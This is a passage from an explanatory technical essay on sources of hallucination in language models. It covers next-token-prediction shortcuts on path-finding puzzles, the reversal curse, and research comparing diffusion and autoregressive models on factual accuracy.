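The network could represent a solution, because anyone with the key can decrypt quickly. With the key built into its parameters, it could answer every question, and opt(G) would be zero. If the key is short, a modest number of examples would also determine it in principle. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, and a secure system leaves no practical way to find the right one. The failure is therefore a form of optimization error that no efficient training method can avoid.

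A training objective that rewards abstention would help, unlike more data or a different network, because a model can easily learn to answer "I don't know" to questions of this form.

### A shortcut learned from correct prefixes

Breaking encryption is hard for every efficient method. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a path-finding puzzle to show that training one token at a time can also fail on a task that is easy when set up differently.

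Several separate paths lead away from a starting point, like the arms of a star. Each point has a number. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between points, the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path from start to goal. For example:

- links: 84→12, 7→56, 31→84, 3→90, 7→31, 56→3
- start 7, goal 12
- answer: 7, 31, 84, 12

Only the step after 7 requires planning, because 7 has two links leading away from it and every other point on the way has only one. The puzzle is easy to solve backward from 12, because only 84 leads to 12, only 31 leads to 84, and only 7 leads to 31.

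In ordinary training, which researchers call teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from a correct prefix. When it predicts 84, 31 is already in the prefix, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 31. With this shortcut, it can learn to predict nearly the whole path without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

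Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn about the goal only from the first step. To get that step right, it has to trace the whole path backwards internally, and a mistake anywhere usually ruins the result. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have 100,000 combinations to search, with almost no sign that it was getting closer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 puzzles each. GPT-Mini and GPT-2 Large are transformers, and only GPT-2 Large had already been pretrained on ordinary text. Mamba has a different architecture, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. All the test puzzles had the same shape as the training puzzles.

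They also tried two changes to the training. In one, the model had to write the path in reverse, starting at the goal. In the other, called teacherless training, they replaced the correct prefix with meaningless tokens, so that the model had to predict every point from the links, start and goal alone. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, for paths of five points including the start:

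| Number of paths | Model | Ordinary training | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | Mamba | 48.5 | 0.0 | 98.5 |
| 5 | GPT-Mini | 19.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
| 5 | GPT-2 Large | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 5 | Mamba | 20.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 |

With ordinary training, all three models solved every training puzzle but did no better on new ones than picking a path at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When they supplied the correct first step, GPT-Mini's accuracy barely fell even on very long paths, so compounding errors did not cause the failure.

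Removing the shortcut is not enough if it also removes the information in the later steps. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, it got 18.9 per cent right with five paths, again no better than chance. Teacherless training keeps the later steps as targets, and with it the model learned the points nearest the goal first, then worked back to the start.

More examples of the same kind would probably not have fixed the failure. The two-path puzzles have eight links, which can appear in 40,320 different orders. With 200,000 puzzles, the models must have seen nearly all of these orders. They still guessed, even though they could have memorized where the answer appears in each order.

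This kind of error does not come from fitting the distribution well. On new puzzles with five paths, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of 1.6 per answer, while a model that plans has a loss of zero. Planning has the lower loss whichever way the model writes the path, but ordinary training gets stuck before it finds that solution. A wrong first step does ruin the answer, as the bad-prefix claim holds, but the model gets that step wrong because training never taught it to choose the right one.

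Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no procedure added after training can repair this failure. That seems too strong for their own puzzle, where a program could try each possible first step, let the model follow the path from there, and keep the path that reaches the goal. This would be much harder for a task with many possible first steps and no quick way to check the result.

Arithmetic has a milder form of the same problem. The sum 347 + 652 is 999, but 347 + 653 is 1000, so the first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the numbers. In tests with three-digit addition, a small transformer learned fastest when it wrote the sum backwards, more slowly with teacherless training, and slowest with the usual digit order and training.

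Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories are affected too, since a writer has to plan a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They also did not test very large models, which may have learned to find paths during pretraining.

### Later work on planning ahead

*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reproduced the basic failure, with autoregressive models again stuck at about 20 per cent on puzzles with five paths. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that earlier work showed that ordinary autoregressive transformers can represent the solution, which rules out approximation error as the cause. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (2025) attributes the failure to optimization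 under the next-token objective.

Several new training objectives let models solve the puzzle while still writing from left to right. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) adds special tokens to the training text and trains the model to predict tokens further ahead from them. GPT-2 Large trained this way solved puzzles of various sizes. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens. A small transformer trained this way solved every test puzzle with five paths, while models that predicted several exact tokens at once failed.

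*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state, and reports scores close to 100 per cent on every puzzle shape tested. In its tests on stories, rival methods that predict several tokens made the model noticeably worse at predicting the next one, so a method meant to improve planning can worsen the fit to ordinary text.

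Another option is to change the data. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps ordinary training but copies a piece of the path and places it early in the answer as a subgoal, so the model has to predict a later part of the path before the first step.

Why the new objectives work is less certain. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that predicting several tokens still had an advantage when the Clever Hans cheat was unavailable, so blocking that cheat cannot be the whole explanation.

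Reasoning models can avoid this difficulty more simply, by tracing the path backwards in writing before they answer. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses these puzzles to study planning inside the network. It avoids reinforcement learning because such training usually lets models write out their intermediate steps, so it would not show whether they can plan without doing so.

### Facts learned in one direction

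Order can also affect which facts a model can recall. Suppose the training data include the sentence "Ada's mother is Eve." A model may correctly name Ada's mother but fail to name Eve's daughter. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023, and found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

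The gap is smaller in more recent tests but has not disappeared. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of facts when the question followed the usual direction and 74 per cent when it was reversed. All 13 models tested except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions. The GPT-4 results came from different questions, so comparing them with these figures doesn't show exactly how much models have improved.

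When the models could choose from a list of answers, nine of the thirteen did better on reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The study concludes that the models have stored the link between the two names but cannot recall it in the direction they weren't trained on. However, a list makes the task easier, because a model can pick the name it associates most with Eve even if it hasn't learned how the two are related.

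The chain rule does not prevent this failure, because it only guarantees that a model can write the sentence "Ada's mother is Eve" in any order with the same probability. "Eve's daughter is Ada" is a different sentence, and a model can give it a low probability without being inconsistent. If the source never uses the second sentence, a model can fit the source without learning it. The singleton theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the answers to different questions are independent, and here one answer follows from the other.

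A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence. "Ada is a doctor" does not imply that any given doctor is Ada. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts only questions whose answer follows from the original fact, such as a question about a daughter after a statement about a mother. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) adds that ordinary sentences can rarely be reversed without a change in meaning. "Night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. Training on such text gives a model some evidence that the two orders are not equivalent.

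This probably isn't the main cause, however. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled sets of facts to separate the effect of word order from whether the models had learned inverse relations, such as mother and child. It found that the models had learned the relations but failed because of the word order. When the training data gave facts in both directions, accuracy was nearly the same for both.

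More data can therefore nearly remove the error, as long as it includes the facts in the missing direction. Repeating "Ada's mother is Eve" would not add that direction. It may be rare on the web, because people write far more about a celebrity than about the celebrity's mother.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to fill in masked words reduces the reversal curse. But the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries, so it may be learning the fact twice instead of deducing one direction from the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a fix that keeps the model autoregressive. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that reversal failures remain even in networks that can use the text on both sides of a gap, so changing the architecture does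 not fully solve the problem.

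## Models that do not write from left to right

If writing from left to right were the main cause of hallucination, models that write in another order should hallucinate much less. Researchers have compared several diffusion language models with autoregressive models of similar size, and most of the diffusion models did slightly worse on questions of fact. But the models also differed in training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing order.

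### How a masked diffusion model learns and writes

Most open-source diffusion language models learn by filling in blanks. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*. Each training step takes a real text, picks a masking rate at random, and hides each token with that probability. The network receives the remaining tokens, on both sides of every gap, and predicts probabilities for the hidden ones. Training lowers the network's cross-entropy loss on the hidden tokens.

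To generate text, the program starts with every token hidden. The network predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and the program keeps a few of the predictions, usually the most confident ones. The network and the program repeat these steps for the remaining tokens, with the network taking the new tokens into account, until none are hidden.

In the example of Ada and Bo, all four sentences contain "was born in", so the program fills in these words first. It might then draw "July" as the month, which makes the name certain to be "Bo". If it draws one token per round at the model's own probabilities, 40 per cent of its sentences are false, the same as when it writes forwards or backwards.

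The chain rule works for any order of tokens, including one the program chooses as it writes. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fixed rule for choosing the next position always defines a proper distribution over texts, provided the choice depends only on the tokens already written.

These models are also trained to fit a distribution. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* that the training loss can be a mixture of fill-in-the-blank losses. With the right weights, this mixture equals the log loss on the whole text, averaged over every order in which the model could write the tokens. A model that matches the source distribution has the lowest possible loss, so the best prediction for an unknown birthday is still to give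 every date equal probability.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem therefore covers these models too. Their argument that training makes δ small applies less exactly, because the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the model's actual log loss.

Diffusion models are usually faster than autoregressive ones because they write several tokens per round, but this adds a new kind of error. The model picks the tokens in a round independently of each other, so it may write "she sell" instead of "she sells" or "they sell". If the Ada and Bo model picks the name and the month in the same round, it can write "Ada was born in July", which is not one of the four original sentences. Only 30 per cent of its sentences are then true (0.5 × 0.4 for Ada in May, plus 0.5 × 0.2 for Bo in March), so its error rate rises from 40 to 70 per cent.

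Many recent models write long texts in blocks, from left to right, and use diffusion only within each block, so they are partly autoregressive.

### Two pairs of language models

Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, compared two diffusion models with autoregressive counterparts. They paired LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar architecture, size and scores on general tests. They also paired Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, which are more closely related because Dream's developers started from Qwen's trained parameters. All four are base models, and none sampled at random. The diffusion models used as many rounds as there were tokens to write.

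The models did three tasks:

- PreciseWikiQA, 5,000 short factual questions based on Wikipedia
- LongWiki, 250 requests for long answers on Wikipedia topics
- NonExistentRefusal, requests to describe 2,000 made-up species and medicines

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. In a sample, it agreed with human annotators 84 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

| Model | Wrong, of PreciseWikiQA answers given | PreciseWikiQA questions declined | LongWiki claims supported | Made-up things treated as real |
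|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 85.94% | 28.72% | 40.8% | 73.35% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 95.13% | 21.40% | 27.1% | 87.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.06% | 18.12% | 37.6% | 94.05% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 92.54% | 26.96% | 34.5% | 98.50% |

Each diffusion model did worse than its counterpart on all three tasks by these measures. However, the first column leaves out questions that a model declined to answer. Dream answered about 67 per cent of all 5,000 questions wrongly and 6 per cent correctly, while Qwen answered about 73 per cent wrongly and 9 per cent correctly. In the other pair, LLaDA was wrong more often whether or not the declined questions are counted.

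Both kinds of model got the large majority of their short answers wrong, which is strong evidence against left-to-right writing being the cause of most hallucinations. The results are weaker evidence that diffusion makes hallucination worse, because the gap between Dream and Qwen, the more closely matched pair, is only 3.5 percentage points.

LLaDA is also a poor test of writing order because Guo and Tan found that its method of choosing which tokens to keep made it write mostly from left to right. Dream departed from that order much more. On LongWiki, Dream's combined score for accuracy and coverage rose each time Guo and Tan doubled the number of rounds, from 128 up to 1,024, while LLaDA's stayed at about 0.27. Dream's improvement fits the idea that choosing many tokens at once causes errors, as in the Ada and Bo example.

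### Broken text and early choices

Guo and Tan also labeled 200 faulty outputs from the two diffusion models by hand. They found three kinds of failure that they consider specific to diffusion:

| Failure | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination: the answer stops abruptly, often because parts written separately don't fit together | 18% | 13% |
| Incomplete denoising: the answer breaks down into meaningless symbols, often after a question about something rare | 60% | 44% |
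| Context intrusion: the answer switches to an unrelated topic, such as a coding tutorial | 38% | 58% |

Some outputs had more than one failure. Guo and Tan think context intrusion starts when the model writes a stray number or programming term far ahead in the text, then fills the gap with words that lead up to it. A wrong word later in the text can thus cause the same kind of error as a wrong prefix.

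Many of these outputs are not hallucinations in the sense of plausible falsehoods, since a string of meaningless symbols would not mislead anyone. Counting them as hallucinations makes diffusion models look worse at handling facts than they may be.

Ordinary masked diffusion models also can't change a token after writing it. In training, the visible tokens are always correct, so the network gets no examples of replacing a wrong one. Guo and Tan argue that hallucinations therefore still snowball, starting from whichever tokens the model writes first, wherever they are in the text. They suggest this partly explains the higher error rates, but they did not test this explanation on models that can revise their tokens.

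### Other differences between the models

LLaDA and LLaMA learned from different data, and one dataset may contain facts that the other lacks. Dream started from Qwen's parameters, but further training changed them and may have weakened some of what Qwen had learned. Guo and Tan also had the diffusion models fill in as many as 1,024 tokens as a single block, which their developers had not explicitly trained them to do. Methods for choosing and revising tokens are much less mature for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones.

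Guo and Tan left post-training out of the main comparison because it affects how often models decline to answer. Their tests of post-trained versions gave mixed results. LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model built from the autoregressive Ling-mini-2.0, was wrong in 89.9 per cent of its short answers, compared with 90.6 per cent for Ling. It treated made-up things as real 39 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Ling. Nearly half of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals contained the phrase "As of now, there is no", so it may simply have learned a habit of refusing.

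The post-trained version of Dream had a LongWiki precision of 95 per cent, but it made only 23 claims across all its answers, while the post-trained Qwen made 13,281. These differences are far larger than those between the base models, so someone comparing post-trained models could easily mistake an effect of post-training for an effect of writing order.

### Describing pictures

Atabuzzaman and Thomas found less consistent results in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (September 2026). They asked six diffusion models and four autoregressive models to describe 500 photographs, then counted how often the models mentioned objects that weren't there. In this task the input contains the correct answer, unlike when a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know.

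| Model | Objects mentioned that were invented | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-VL (diffusion) | 11.7% | 23.2% |
| InternVL2.5 (autoregressive) | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-Next (autoregressive) | 14.5% | 30.1% |
| Dimple, writing left to right | 16.2% | 31.6% |
| Dimple (diffusion) | 19.6% | 34.5% |

Dream-VL invented fewer objects than any other model in the study. Its descriptions averaged 76 words, compared with 84 for InternVL2.5. This difference in length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because another diffusion model, MMaDA, wrote even shorter descriptions and invented more objects.

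Dimple and LLaVA-Next were trained on the same data, but Dimple invented more objects. Atabuzzaman and Thomas then had Dimple write from left to right, without changing its parameters, and it invented fewer. They call the improvement modest, since Dimple still did much worse than the best models, but the change closed about two thirds of the gap with LLaVA-Next on the first measure. In a second diffusion model, LaViDa-LLaDA, the same change lowered the rate only from 18.4 to 17.5 per cent.

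Dimple may be unusually good at writing from left to right, because its developers trained it autoregressively before switching to diffusion. Dimple and LLaVA-Next may also differ in other ways, such as the part of the network that processes images. Still, both models that Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested this way hallucinated less when writing from left to right, the opposite of what the bad-prefix claim predicts.

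They also recorded when two diffusion models wrote each object. On average, invented objects appeared 22 to 26 rounds later than real ones, out of 128 rounds. This is partly because the program writes its most confident predictions first. But a late error can have an early cause. For example, if the model has already written "a" and "on the shelf", it has to put something between them.

A model can keep its first guess even when it is free to change it, as LaViDa-LLaDA did in a test with multiple-choice questions about birds. When the correct option was shorter than the wrong ones, the model chose correctly only 6.4 per cent of the time. It usually wrote its answer in the last of eight rounds, but in 97.3 per cent of cases that answer was the one it had favoured in the first round. Letting the model revise tokens it had already written would not help much here, because its preference hardly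 changed before it wrote the answer.

### Blends of real images

Image generators provide earlier evidence that models can invent things without writing from left to right. They typically start from random noise and refine the whole picture at each step. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained one on simple pictures with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training picture had two of the same shape, but some generated pictures did. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced hands with extra or missing fingers.

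To find the cause, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on numbers instead of pictures. The 50,000 training numbers formed three tight clusters, or modes, around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell between neighbouring clusters, where the training data had none. Aithal and colleagues call this *mode interpolation*.

At each step, a diffusion model of this kind estimates which way to move a noisy value to make it more probable. A value just below 1.5 should move towards 1, and a value just above it should move towards 2. The correct direction therefore changes abruptly at 1.5, but the network learned a more gradual change. It moved values near 1.5 too little, so some never reached a cluster.

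All three clusters were clear in the data, so the errors came from the network's imperfect approximation rather than from a missing fact. The blends became rarer with more training data, more refinement steps, and greater distance between the clusters.

The mechanism doesn't transfer directly to text, because no token lies halfway between "May" and "June". A sentence that combines one person's name with another's birthday resembles the pictures with two triangles, but it may have a different cause, such as the model choosing both words in the same round.

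### Where writing in any order helps

Writing in any order has a clear advantage when many parts of an answer constrain one another. In *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied three such tasks: solving logic puzzles, assigning nurses to shifts, and scheduling jobs on machines. They took post-trained versions of LLaDA and LLaMA, each with 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on the same 30,000 examples per task.

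LLaMA solved 34.6 per cent of the logic puzzles and LLaDA solved 78.4 per cent. LLaDA could start with whichever grid cell the clues determined most clearly, while LLaMA had to fill in the cells in a set order.

Jeon and colleagues then let LLaDA revise its work. Their program tracks the model's average confidence about the cells it has not yet filled. If a new entry lowers this average, the program removes it and tries several alternatives. This raised accuracy on the puzzles to 90.4 per cent and the share of valid nurse rosters from 73.0 to 76.4 per cent. For job scheduling, the program instead generated ten schedules when confidence was low and kept the best, which raised the share of optimal schedules from 70.0 to 80.2 per cent.

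Giving LLaMA more chances to correct itself helped much less. Even when a checker listed the clues it had violated, it solved only 36.6 per cent of the puzzles. But LLaMA had learned to write answers without working through the puzzle first. GPT-5.4, which reasons before it answers and had no special training on these puzzles, solved 73.2 per cent. It also did better than LLaDA on the nurse rosters.

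These results support a version of the bad-prefix claim for problems whose answers follow from the prompt. But revising cannot supply a missing fact, such as a birthday.

Other methods build revision into the model itself. Kuleshov and colleagues describe *remasking*, in which the program hides some of the tokens it has written and predicts them again. On a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, remasking scored 0.40 with 1,024 steps and 0.66 with 4,096. Ordinary masked diffusion scored 0.04, and an autoregressive model scored 0.76. This measure doesn't test whether the text is true.

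Another approach replaces tokens with random ones during training instead of hiding them, so the model learns to correct wrong tokens. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model of this type, made by retraining the autoregressive Gemma 4. The model can revise any token in the 256-token block it is writing, but it can't change the block after finishing it.

DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right with the same parameters, and it scored higher that way on 19 of the 20 tests in the report. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 73.2 per cent with diffusion and 79.8 per cent from left to right, while the original Gemma 4 scored 82.3 per cent. None of these tests measures hallucination directly. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of order from that of speed, because in diffusion mode the model produced about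 20 tokens each time the network ran.

### Compute and data

Diffusion models also tend to need more computing power to fit text equally well. A widely cited estimate was that a masked diffusion model needs 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive one to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check this figure. They found a gap of 17.8 times with the older way of measuring loss, which averages over random writing orders even though the models don't generate text in random orders in practice. The gap fell to 12.8 times when they measured loss for the order the models actually use.

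Writing in blocks of 32 tokens and using a more efficient architecture reduced the gap to 7.8 times, and blocks of four tokens reduced it to 3.0. A model that writes four tokens at a time is close to an autoregressive one, so part of the improvement comes from having less freedom in the order it writes tokens. Wang and colleagues take the benefit of blocks as evidence that some left-to-right structure helps models learn language.

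The comparison changes when data are scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that when training repeats the same text, autoregressive models do better at first but stop improving sooner than diffusion models. Autoregressive models benefited nearly as much from repeated text as from new text for up to about four passes, and diffusion models for up to about 100. A likely reason is that masking gives the diffusion model a different prediction task on each pass. An experiment that matches compute could therefore favour autoregressive models, while one with a small dataset and plenty of compute could favour diffusion.

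### A cleaner experiment

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) controlled more of these differences by training one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, for the same number of steps and on the same hardware. By step 14,000 of 20,000, the autoregressive model had begun to overfit (to fit its training examples at the expense of new text), while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. The same amount of training therefore didn't produce an equally good fit. The study measured fluency and variety rather than factual accuracy, which made-up stories would test poorly.

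A test of hallucination could train a left-to-right model and a model that writes in another order on invented biographies, so that the researchers know which facts appear in the data, how often, and in what wording. The models should have the same number of parameters and, as far as possible, the same architecture. The researchers should compare them once after training with equal compute and again at equal loss on new text, with each model's loss measured for the order in which it writes. Both should write one token at a time, sampled from the model's own probabilities, because greedy decoding and writing several tokens at once can themselves change the error rate. Neither should have any post-training, and the researchers should count broken text separately from false statements.

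The data should also include an alternative to guessing. Suppose that when a birthday comes up, the source gives the date 80 per cent of the time and otherwise describes it as private. For people whose birthdays are missing from the data, two well-fitted models should each invent a date about 80 per cent of the time. If the autoregressive model invented dates clearly more often than the diffusion model at equal loss, that would be evidence for the bad-prefix claim. Running each model in both orders, with the same parameters, would then help to show whether the difference arises during writing or training.
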